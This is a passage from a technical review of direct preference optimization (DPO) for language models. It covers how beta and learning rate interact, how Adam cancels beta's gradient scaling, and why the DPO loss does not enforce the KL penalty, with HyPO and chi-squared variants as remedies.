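| Model | Training data | β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | TL;DR | 0.05 | 7 × 10^−7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 10 × 10^−7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 10 × 10^−7 |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 3 × 10^−7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 0.1 | 5 × 10^−7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Mathematics | 0.05 | 3 × 10^−7 |

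On UltraFeedback, the best β stayed at or below 0.01 even with a tuned learning rate, so Liu and colleagues' low optimum was probably not just a side effect of their learning rate. That optimum doesn't carry over to other data. For the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the best β was five times larger for summaries than for general instructions, and the best values for mathematics were close to the traditional 0.1. Several of the best learning rates lie at the edge of the tested range, so better combinations of β and learning rate may exist outside it.

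Performance depended less on the exact β and learning rate than the table might suggest. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the three best combinations had an average length-controlled win rate of 26.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The best DPO run reached 26.8%, compared with 10.3% for the SFT model.

To draw the frontiers, the team kept the best learning rate for each β and plotted score against KL. With 8-billion-parameter models, DPO and other losses that compare the two responses directly reached higher scores than losses that treat each response separately. With 3-billion-parameter models, the frontiers overlapped within their margins of error for both summaries and instructions.

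The reference model made a difference mainly at the extremes. DPO's frontier started near zero KL at high β, while methods without a reference model already showed some divergence at their highest β values. Methods with a reference model also tended to lose less quality when the learning rate was badly matched to β, but their best scores were no higher. This suggests that the reference model makes training less sensitive to poorly chosen settings without raising the quality that careful tuning can reach.

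These frontiers do not isolate the effect of β, because the learning rate can change from one point to the next. The KL figures are also approximate because the team sampled answers at a temperature of 0.9 and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so the samples don't follow the policy's full distribution. Rafailov and colleagues had sampled at a temperature of 1.0 for the TL;DR curves.

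### Reporting beta and KL together

KL measures how far the policy is from the reference model, and quality can rise or fall as that distance grows. A policy with a low KL may have learned very little, or it may have learned efficiently. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, the better policy had the higher KL in one comparison and the lower KL in another. Updating the reference model during training, as TR-DPO does, can also change the quality reached at a given KL. KL is most useful within a single setup, where a series of checkpoints can show whether the win rate is still rising or has passed its peak.

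β alone is even harder to interpret. The sweep with tuned learning rates made one pass over UltraFeedback, or about 480 updates with batches of 128 pairs, whereas Liu and colleagues made three passes in much smaller batches. Both included β = 0.01, but there is no reason to expect the same KL from such different amounts of training. Nor does a smaller β guarantee a larger KL, as Kruzhilov's runs at a fixed learning rate showed.

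Results are much easier to compare when a paper reports β together with the learning rate, number of updates, batch size and measured KL. The paper also needs to state the KL's direction, its unit (per token or per response) and the sampling settings. A reader who sees a poor score at β = 0.01 can then check whether the policy had moved too far from the reference model or had barely moved.

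## The 2026 HelpSteer3 experiment: beta also sets the size of the update

Kruzhilov explains why a smaller β can leave the policy closer to its reference model. β appears in two places in the gradient of the DPO loss. In one, it determines how soon a pair's contribution to the update shrinks as the margin grows. In the other, it multiplies the whole update.

### Two places for beta in the gradient

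For one pair, the DPO loss −log σ(βΔ) can also be written as log(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Its derivative with respect to the margin is

dL/dΔ = −β · e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)) = −β · σ(−βΔ)

The minus sign means that the loss falls as the margin grows. Training adjusts the weights θ rather than the margin itself, so by the chain rule the full gradient is this derivative times ∇Δ, the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights. Plain gradient descent, or SGD, subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η:

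θ ← θ + η · β · σ(−βΔ) · ∇Δ

At the first step, Δ is 0 and σ(0) is 1/2, so the derivative is −β/2. Halving β halves the first update, just as halving the learning rate would.

Rafailov and colleagues gave this gradient, with β in front, in the original DPO paper. They mainly discussed the σ factor, which gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Kruzhilov worked out how the β in front affects training.

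The size of the derivative, β · σ(−βΔ), changes with the margin as follows:

| Margin Δ | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.0048 | 0.0005 |
| 50 | 0.00067 | 0.0038 | 0.00049 |
| 100 | 0.0000045 | 0.0027 | 0.00048 |

The gradient at the start of training is ten times as large with β = 0.1 as with β = 0.01, but at a margin of 50 it is less than a fifth as large. With β = 0.001, the gradient hardly shrinks between margins of 0 and 50, but it is small from the start. A run with a small β can therefore reach a large margin only with enough training steps.

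### The sweep on HelpSteer3

Kruzhilov tested this on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preference judgments from NVIDIA, with 36,299 pairs for training and 1,920 for validation. The policy and the reference model both started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. These matrices had about 33 million parameters. Each run used plain SGD with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10^−4 and made six passes over the training data, for a total of 9,078 updates in batches of 24.

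The first sweep used four values of β across a 20-fold range, with five random seeds for each. If the derivative starts at −β/2, the initial gradient divided by β should be the same in every run. The average absolute gradient per weight was 4.12 × 10^−6 at β = 0.0005 and 1.64 × 10^−5 at β = 0.002, which gives ratios of 0.00823 and 0.00822. The ratio stayed constant to within about 2% across all four values. Calculus guarantees this at the first step, so the check mainly confirms that the code and measurements are sound.

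The final reverse KL is more informative:

| β | KL per token |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 |

On the standard reading, the run with β = 0.0005 should have moved furthest. It barely moved at all.

In a denser sweep of 14 values, the peak was slightly higher, with a KL of 1.00 at β = 0.0025 and 0.99 at β = 0.003. These distances are large, totaling about 200 for a 200-token answer. Beyond the peak, KL fell steadily to 0.01 at β = 0.3. The standard reading is therefore right about the direction over a hundredfold range of β, including most of the values developers use, and is wrong only below the peak.

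### A model of where training stops

To explain this shape, Kruzhilov assumes that a pair stops affecting the policy once the size of its derivative falls below some tolerance τ. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives

1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)) = τ/β

and solving for the margin gives

Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

The derivative starts at its maximum, β/2. If β is 2τ or less, the derivative never exceeds the tolerance and the policy doesn't move. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. For large β, Δ* shrinks roughly as log(β/τ)/β, because the derivative fades after only a small change in the margin.

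The peak lies in between. Writing v for β/τ − 1 and setting the derivative of Δ* with respect to β to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v. The solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the peak is at β ≈ 4.6τ. With τ = 0.0006, the formula compares with the dense sweep as follows (dashes mark values of β that the sweep did not include):

| β | Δ* from the formula | Measured mean margin | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | no movement | 16 | 0.04 |
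| 0.001 | no movement | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.00276 | 464 | – | – |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 51 | – | – |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The formula describes the limit for a single idealized pair, while the measured figures are averages over the validation pairs, so only the shapes are comparable. Kruzhilov fitted the formula with a free vertical scale and got τ = 0.00064 and a scale of 0.35. The fitted curve gives mean margins of about 150 at β = 0.0025, 94 at 0.01 and 7 at 0.3, compared with measured margins of 152, 75 and 12. The match is fair for such a simple model, but τ came from the same sweep, so the position of the peak is not an independent prediction.

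The dead zone is the weakest part. It should extend to β = 0.0012, yet the policy at 0.001 reached a KL of 0.35. Slow training explains these runs better than a complete stop. While βΔ is small, each update widens the margin by about ηβg²/2, where η is the learning rate and g is the length of ∇Δ. In Kruzhilov's logs, g starts near 250, and the learning rates of all the updates add up to about 0.91. The final margin should then be roughly 28,000 times β, or 14 at β = 0.0005 and 28 at β = 0.001. The measured values were 16 and 28. The agreement is partly luck, since g comes from batch averages and grows during training, but it suggests that the policies were moving in the expected direction and ran out of training steps.

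τ is therefore a property of the whole training setup. It combines gradient noise, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps, and in Kruzhilov's model it is inversely proportional to the learning rate. A higher rate should move the peak to a smaller β. There is some evidence for this from the HH dialogues, where Kruzhilov trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at five times the learning rate. There, β = 0.001 separated chosen from rejected responses better than β = 0.01 did, the reverse of the order on HelpSteer3. The data and the model differ too, so this is only weak support.

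### The same loss from different policies

The DPO loss depends on β and Δ only through their product, so policies trained with different β can have the same loss at very different margins. A margin of 152 at β = 0.001 lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.620, the same reduction that a margin of 1.52 gives at β = 0.1. The loss curve can therefore be nearly flat even when the policy has changed a great deal.

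Kruzhilov demonstrated this with pairs of SGD runs in which the product of β and the learning rate was the same. These are the validation results after six epochs, with the smaller β first in each cell:

| Data and model | β | DPO loss | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-4B | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.521 / 0.522 | 0.81 / 0.28 |
| UltraFeedback, Ministral-3B | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.662 / 0.659 | 0.72 / 0.12 |
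| HelpSteer3, Qwen3-4B | 0.05 / 0.1 | 0.583 / 0.585 | 0.085 / 0.008 |
| HH, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.005 / 0.015 | 0.661 / 0.659 | 4.06 / 1.33 |

In the first comparison, the validation losses are almost identical, but the KL differs by a factor of about three, and the quality of the answers differs too. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over four seeds, was 48.6% at β = 0.01 and 62.4% at β = 0.02. The β = 0.02 policy, which had moved less, also scored about two points higher on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as limits on length.

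The losses converge because the two runs begin by widening the margin at about the same rate. The run with the larger β then has the larger βΔ, so its loss falls faster. After half an epoch, the losses on UltraFeedback were 0.566 at β = 0.02 and 0.573 at β = 0.01. But its gradient also shrinks sooner, so the other run catches up in βΔ by building a larger margin. The losses matched less closely on the HH dialogues, where the validation losses differed by up to 0.03 during training and the training losses never overlapped.

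Choosing β by the lowest validation loss is therefore a mistake. Losses from checkpoints of a single run are still comparable because β is fixed. To compare runs with different β, Kruzhilov uses −log σ of the policy's own log-probability gap, with no β inside the σ. The reference model's gap is the same in every run, so this figure falls whenever the policy separates the same pairs more strongly. Like ranking accuracy, it doesn't measure the quality of the answers.

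### Dividing the loss by beta

Kruzhilov's remedy is to subtract the starting loss, log 2, and divide by β:

L_norm = (1/β) · log( (1 + e^(−βΔ)) / 2 )

Subtracting a constant from the loss and dividing it by a positive β don't change which weights minimize it. The derivative is now −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β. The learning rate alone therefore sets the size of the first update, but β still controls how quickly the gradient fades as the margin grows. Kruzhilov calls this the centered-softplus loss, after the softplus function log(1 + e^x) and the shift that makes the loss zero at Δ = 0.

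The stopping rule changes too. Setting σ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives

Δ* = (1/β) · log( (1 − τ)/τ )

For a fixed τ below 1/2, this limit has no dead zone and no peak, and a smaller β always allows a larger margin.

With SGD, training on the normalized loss at learning rate η takes the same steps as training on the standard loss at rate η/β. The four comparisons in the table above therefore vary β while holding the normalized learning rate fixed. In all four, the smaller β produced the larger KL. The standard reading of β holds in these experiments once its effect on update size is removed.

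The normalized loss makes the DPO setup clearer but doesn't produce a better policy. Kruzhilov compared it with standard DPO on HelpSteer3 at matching learning rates, with eight seeds each. The length-controlled win rates were 55.5% for the normalized loss and 54.7% for standard DPO, a difference well within the noise. On UltraFeedback, the normalized runs at β = 0.01 and β = 0.02 scored 49.4% and 63.4%, reproducing the gap between the standard runs. The normalized loss also made the difference between the two settings visible during training. In a shorter comparison of the same settings, the final normalized training losses were −17.5 and −9.0, while the standard losses were nearly the same.

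The new formula also has a limit at β = 0, where the loss becomes −Δ/2 and its gradient doesn't shrink as the margin grows. Kruzhilov found training at this limit less stable than at any positive β tested and doesn't recommend it as a default.

### Adam cancels most of the effect

Plain SGD makes the effect of β on update size easy to see, but developers usually train language models with Adam or with AdamW, a version that handles weight decay separately. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the optimizer so that the scale of the gradients hardly matters. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. After a correction for the first few steps, the update is

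−η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant, 10^−8 by default, that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by β multiplies m by β and v by β². The square root of v then also grows by a factor of β, and the two factors cancel. Only ε breaks the symmetry. If m and v now stand for the averages without the factor β, the update in DPO is

−η · m / (√v + ε/β)

When ε/β is much smaller than √v, β has almost no effect on the size of the step. When ε/β is much larger than √v, the step is proportional to β, as in SGD. The step is half its full size when β = ε/√v.

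Kruzhilov estimated this threshold from training logs. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, it fell from about 6.5 × 10^−7 at the start of training to 4.4 × 10^−8 at the end because the gradients grew. For Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, it was about 1.1 × 10^−5 at the start of training on the HH dialogues. When β is nine times the threshold, a step loses only a tenth of its size, so the reduction is negligible at β = 0.01 or 0.1.

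In the AdamW experiment on UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B for six epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7. With β = 0.001, the policy clearly learned. With β at 10^−6 or below, the loss stayed near 0.693 and the KL close to zero. The flat loss is weak evidence at such small values of β, but the near-zero KL shows that these policies hardly moved.

However, the estimated threshold doesn't fully explain this result. At β = 10^−6, it implies first steps of about 60% of full size, and nearly full-sized steps by the end. The estimate assumes that all 33 million trained parameters have gradients of typical size. Parameters with much smaller gradients would have their steps reduced more, which could account for part of the discrepancy. Whatever the cause, the runs that stalled used values of β thousands of times smaller than those in ordinary use, so they don't show that a dead zone affects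 normal AdamW training.

A more relevant AdamW experiment used the normalized loss on HelpSteer3. The policies trained with β = 0 and β = 0.002 learned the most, and the one with β = 0.015 learned the least. When β is well above the threshold, AdamW takes nearly the same steps with the standard loss as with the normalized one. These results suggest that the peak Kruzhilov found near β = 0.0025 with SGD would not appear at the same value under AdamW.

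The stopping formula doesn't hold for Adam either. As margins grow, the factor σ(−βΔ) shrinks the gradients, but if they all shrink slowly and together, Adam scales the steps back up. Steps get smaller when gradients from successive batches point in different directions, because the gradients then cancel out in the average m while their squares still add up in v. Kingma and Ba expected this to happen near an optimum. In most runs, the learning-rate schedule also shrinks the steps.

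Under Adam, β matters mainly through the relative weight of the pairs. At β = 0.1, the σ factor gives a pair with a margin of 0 about 11,000 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 100, so the second pair, which the model has already learned, barely affects training. At β = 0.01, the ratio is only 1.9, and training continues to widen both margins. A small β can therefore move the policy further even when every step has the same size. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same two effects, on weighting and on gradient scale, for a related loss that divides log-probabilities by response length.

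The original DPO experiments already had this protection because Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop by default. Like Adam, RMSprop divides gradients by their recent size, so the β in front of the DPO gradient would have had little effect on the updates.

Cancellation depends on ε. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) describes how ε dominates once gradients become smaller than it, and proposes a version of Adam without ε. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports AdamW runs on HelpSteer3 with ε = 10^−5, a thousand times the default. In Kruzhilov's Qwen3-4B run, that setting would raise the initial threshold to about 6.5 × 10^−4, and steps would be a tenth smaller at β ≈ 0.006. Some sweeps include smaller values of β. The figures would differ for another model, but a paper that tests very small values of β should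 report ε.

### Reading a sweep at one learning rate

With SGD, a sweep over β at a fixed learning rate changes both the size of the updates and how β limits the margin. If quality improves as β rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the cause may be larger updates, and a higher learning rate at β = 0.001 might give the same gain. Isolating the effect on the margin requires a learning rate proportional to 1/β. With Adam and a small ε, a fixed learning rate keeps the step sizes similar, although the best rate may still depend on β.

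This helps explain why papers disagree about the effect of β. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* swept β at one learning rate and concluded that a smaller value weakens the preference signal. That fits the left side of Kruzhilov's curve, but only if the optimizer preserves the factor β in the weight update. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model that edits molecules to improve their properties. At a fixed learning rate, a larger β led to smaller edits, fewer successes and molecules slightly more similar to the originals. Raising the learning rate generally had the reverse effect. These results match both the right side of the curve and the effect that the relative weighting of pairs would have under Adam.

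Gradient scaling probably doesn't explain why low values of β worked best on UltraFeedback. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* used Adam with tuned learning rates, and low values still worked best. The dead zone doesn't explain the collapse of Tulu 2 at β = 0.005 either, because a policy stuck near its reference model would have kept writing normally.

Kruzhilov's measurements come from four models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters, all trained with LoRA. The gradient formula holds for any model, but the height and position of the KL peak may differ in larger models or when training updates every weight. Measuring KL in standard DPO with AdamW, across the usual range of β and at several learning rates, would test more directly how much the effect matters in practice.

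Adam cancels a factor common to all gradients, but not one that differs between pairs in the same batch. An adaptive method that gives each pair its own β therefore also changes how much each pair contributes to the update.

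## A three-response example: why the DPO loss does not enforce the KL penalty

The DPO loss does not limit how far the policy can move from the reference model. Two policies can have exactly the same loss even though one stays close to the reference model and the other almost always gives an answer that the reference model would practically never give. The optimizer, the learning rate and the number of updates determine how far the policy moves in a given run.

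### Two policies, one loss

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of about 0.5 each and C one in a million. The training data compare only A with B and favor A. We train with β = 0.1 until the margin Δ between A and B is 10, so βΔ = 1. Training would also converge to this margin if judges preferred A 73% of the time.

The reference model makes A and B equally likely, so a margin of 10 requires the policy to make A about 22,000 times as likely as B. Many policies do this. Call two of them the A policy and the C policy, after the response that each mostly gives:

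| | Reference model | A policy | C policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.01 |
| Probability of B | 0.5 | 4.5 × 10^−5 | 4.5 × 10^−7 |
| Probability of C | 10^−6 | 10^−10 | 0.99 |
| Margin Δ | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.69 | 13.6 |

The A policy's reverse KL is about log 2, because the policy doubles the probability of A, the response it nearly always gives. For the C policy, response C contributes 0.99 × log(0.99 / 10^−6) = 13.67 to the reverse KL, A contributes −0.04, and B contributes almost nothing.

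Now evaluate the KL-regularized objective from which DPO is derived, the average reward minus β times the reverse KL. Let A have a reward of 1 and the other responses 0:

- Reference model: 0.5 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.5
- A policy: 1.00 − 0.1 × 0.69 = 0.93
- C policy: 0.01 − 0.1 × 13.63 = −1.35

The A policy and the C policy have the same DPO loss, even though the A policy is optimal on this objective and the C policy is far worse on it than the model before DPO training.

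Raising β doesn't fix this, because β affects the ratio of A to B but doesn't constrain C's share at any value. At β = 1, a margin of 1 gives the same loss, so A needs to be only 2.7 times as likely as B. The policy can still put 99% of its probability on C and divide the remaining 1% between A and B in that proportion.

The DPO loss does not enforce the KL penalty because it depends only on probability ratios between responses in the data. Multiplying the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, and if that factor is below one, the freed probability can go to any other response. Reverse KL, by contrast, is an average over the policy's own responses, which for the C policy are nearly always C. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), published the same year as DPO, notes that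 DPO and IPO control the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how close each probability stays to the reference model's, so the best policy is usually not unique.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, gave a similar example in which the reference probability of the third response is exactly zero. They also proved that every policy RLHF can produce from a preference dataset minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot produce some of the policies that minimize it. The second result depends on the reference probability being exactly zero. If the reference model gives C any nonzero probability, the C policy is the best policy for some reward, namely one that rates A 1 point above B and C 1.77 points above A. A separate reward model trained without C could make the same mistake, and RLHF would then produce the C policy too.

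A limit on the rewards usually protects RLHF. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and A has a reward of 1, the KL-regularized optimum gives C a probability of at most two in a million.

### When the two objectives agree

DPO and the KL-regularized objective have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the comparisons connect all possible responses, directly or through other responses. The data must also include enough verdicts to show how often judges prefer each response, and the policy must be able to represent the optimum. Minimizing the loss then sets every margin to the reward gap divided by β. Only one policy has these margins, because its probabilities must add up to one. In the example, repeated comparisons of A with C would be enough to rule out the C policy.

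A language model can write far too many responses for any dataset to connect them all. Even in the three-response example, if the reference model generated the pairs, C would appear in only about one pair in 500,000.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the claimed equivalence requires the implicit reward to be right for every response. Supervised training can at best make it accurate on average over text like the training data. The C policy meets that weaker standard almost perfectly. After a constant shift, which doesn't affect preferences, its implicit reward is exactly right for A and B and 2.8 points too high for C. The squared error, averaged over the reference model's responses, is less than 0.00001.

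Song and colleagues prove that such accuracy does not bound the reverse KL. Their proof also uses three responses, and the reference model gives the third zero probability. If the implicit reward is too low by a small amount s for each of the other two, the policy gives each of them e^(−s/β) times its optimal probability, and the third response gets the rest. With s = 0.01, the third response gets 9.5% of the probability when β = 0.1 and 63% when β = 0.01. The reverse KL is infinite in both cases because the policy gives positive probability to a response that has none under the reference model.

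DPO does have a guarantee under what Song and colleagues call global coverage, where no policy under consideration gives any response more than M times its reference probability. The shortfall from the optimum is then at most proportional to M times the square root of the average squared error. In the three-response example, M is about a million, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

RLHF needs a weaker condition than DPO because its objective limits the reverse KL. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the reverse KL of the best policy is at most 2R/β. The best policy must score at least as well on the RLHF objective as the reference model, whose KL is zero, so its KL penalty cannot exceed its gain in reward over the reference model, which is at most 2R. With R = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10, which excludes the C policy.

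### Failures that better coverage would not fix

Even perfect coverage does not guarantee a good result, because a language model has far fewer weights than possible responses and cannot represent every distribution over them. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO selects the implicit reward that best fits the comparisons, but only from the rewards the model can express. When the true reward is not one of these, the result depends on which pairs are common in the data.

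In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, responses P, Q and S have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one-third. The policy has a single weight θ, and the probabilities of P, Q and S are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising θ makes P more likely and Q less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between P and S, DPO raises θ to fit them, even though Q is the best response. With β = 10 and only comparisons of P with S, θ settles at 0.1 and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. The reverse KL is only 0.003, so a policy can get worse while staying close to the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the loss so that it can fit rewards that the policy cannot express.

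*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that, for every pair, the reference model's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses be greater than minus the reward gap divided by β. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the threshold is −10. The earlier pair has a reference gap of −40, so it fails this condition, and the KL-regularized optimum still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

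This condition determines whether the optimum ranks a pair correctly, but it is less convincing as a condition for equivalence. DPO's derivation holds whether the optimum's gap is positive or negative. The three-response example also meets the condition easily, with a reference gap of 0, yet the DPO loss is the same for the A policy and the C policy.

### What starting at the reference model does

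DPO training starts at the reference model and takes a limited number of small steps, so it doesn't pick at random among policies with a low loss. This may be enough to keep the policy reasonable without an explicit penalty. Gopalan and colleagues therefore say it's unclear whether DPO could produce the policy in the proof by Song and colleagues.

The defense holds in the three-response example. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Following the gradient of the margin raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. When training from the reference model reaches a margin of 10, A has a probability of 0.99995, and C's probability has fallen from one in a million to about one in 74 million.

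A real language model uses the same weights for every response instead of a separate score for each, so training on A and B also changes the probability of C. Moving from the reference model to the C policy would require the log-probability of C to rise by 17.7 relative to A, while that of A rose by 10 relative to B. That could happen if C exaggerates whatever distinguishes A from B.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyzes this effect in a bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently and ignores order. DPO there moves probability away from the chosen response and towards sequences made up entirely of the words that most distinguish it from the rejected one. Suppose the chosen response is "the answer is yes", the rejected one is "the answer is no", and the five words start out equally likely. The probabilities change as follows:

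| Margin | "the answer is yes" | "yes yes yes yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.24 |

The chosen response is still more likely than it was at the start when the margin is 2, but by a margin of 4 it has lost more than half its original probability. Early stopping can limit this drop, but training may then end before the model has learned from other pairs whose responses differ more.

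Shared weights can also help. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 features, with rewards that depended on the features, and compared only the first 50. DPO raised the probability of the best response even though it was not among those 50, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. In a second simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the responses outside the data, although it had no information about whether they were good.

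Xu and colleagues trained small neural networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. In one case, DPO raised a response's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the response was missing from the data. The shift was much smaller than in their constructed example, but it came from ordinary training that started at the reference model.

Experiments on language models suggest that the protection weakens during training. In the summarization runs in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, much as in the earlier TL;DR experiments. The loss does not pull the policy back once it has drifted, so the starting point matters less as training continues. These runs do not show how much of the protection came from the starting point, the small steps or the way the model generalizes.

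Early stopping also requires a good signal for when to stop. The earlier sweeps gave reason to doubt validation loss as that signal, and Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) share those doubts in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. In the three-response example, an extreme case, the A policy and the C policy would have the same validation loss on held-out comparisons of A with B.

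### Penalizing KL on sampled responses

The most direct repair is to compute the missing penalty. Song and colleagues do this in hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which minimizes

L_DPO + λ · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

At each step, the policy generates responses to some of the prompts, and the algorithm uses their log ratios to estimate the gradient of the KL term. These responses need no preference labels, so HyPO requires no reward model. In the three-response example, the C policy would produce C in nearly every sample, with a log ratio of 13.8, and the penalty would lower C's probability. The KL term is 12.9λ larger for the C policy than for the A policy. The weight of the enforced penalty is now λ, while β has the same role in the DPO loss as before.

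Song and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR summaries, training Pythia models for one epoch:

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO lowered the KL by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, and the summaries improved. It also kept the 2.8-billion-parameter model closer to its reference over five epochs. On UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 26.0% before training to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO.

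The summarization table has only one DPO setting per model size, so it doesn't show whether a larger β or fewer updates could have done as well as HyPO. HyPO is also less simple than DPO because it generates text during training, which takes time.

A KL penalty can fail even when training enforces it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if extreme errors in the reward are common enough, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, yet be no better than it. The reward models they tested did not appear to have such errors.

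### Replacing KL with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues argue that KL is the wrong penalty because it grows too slowly. Reverse KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π_θ/π_ref over the policy's responses, while the chi-squared divergence depends on the average of the ratio itself. In the three-response example, the reverse KL is 0.69 for the A policy and 13.6 for the C policy, but the average ratio is 2 for the A policy and about 980,000 for the C policy.

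Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss. With z for the ratio π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), the loss becomes

L = −log σ( β [ φ(z_w) − φ(z_l) ] )

φ(z) = z + log z

χPO adds z to DPO's log z, and this extra term comes from the chi-squared penalty. χPO still needs the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the policy then no longer determines the reward. χPO also clips the quantity inside σ to a fixed range.

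The extra term limits how much the best policy can raise the probability of any response. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the largest increase is a factor of about exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone and about 1 + R/β under the combined penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows why this helps when the reward is wrong. The reference model gives a decent answer, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, an excellent one with a reward of 1 and a worthless one, have a probability of 0.05 each. A fourth answer, also worthless, has the remaining probability of 0.4. With only ten comparisons, the data may include neither rare answer, and the learned reward may confuse the two.

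At β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty then gives the worthless rare answer 94% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.03. Under the combined penalty, the best policy gives that answer 26% of the time and the decent one 72%, and its average true reward is 0.36. The reference model's average is 0.30.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the reference model covers well, even if it covers others badly. DPO has no such guarantee. The χPO proof assumes that the responses in the data come from the reference model and that implicit rewards stay bounded for every response. For responses outside the data, the guarantee depends largely on the second assumption, which rules out the C policy because its implicit reward for C under χPO would be about 99,000. But the loss doesn't enforce the bound for those responses, because the clipping applies only to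 training pairs.

In the experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR with both methods. Win rates are averages over three seeds:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the same β, χPO also had a much lower reverse KL, partly because it adds a second penalty with the same weight, so the same β restrains it more. The difference between the two methods' best scores is within the noise. χPO's advantage in this experiment is that it tolerates long training and a badly chosen β.

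### Using reference-generated text or several policies

Another option is to add a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO that trains the policy to keep giving the reference model's responses a high probability. This is equivalent to penalizing forward KL. It takes little compute, because the reference model can generate the responses once, before training. In the three-response example, the forward KL is 4.3 for the A policy and 8.9 for the C policy, so the penalty distinguishes them. But it also heavily penalizes the A policy for abandoning B, which is what the preference data trains it to do. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with this term can still overoptimize unless the set of possible policies is convex, a condition that language models do not meet.

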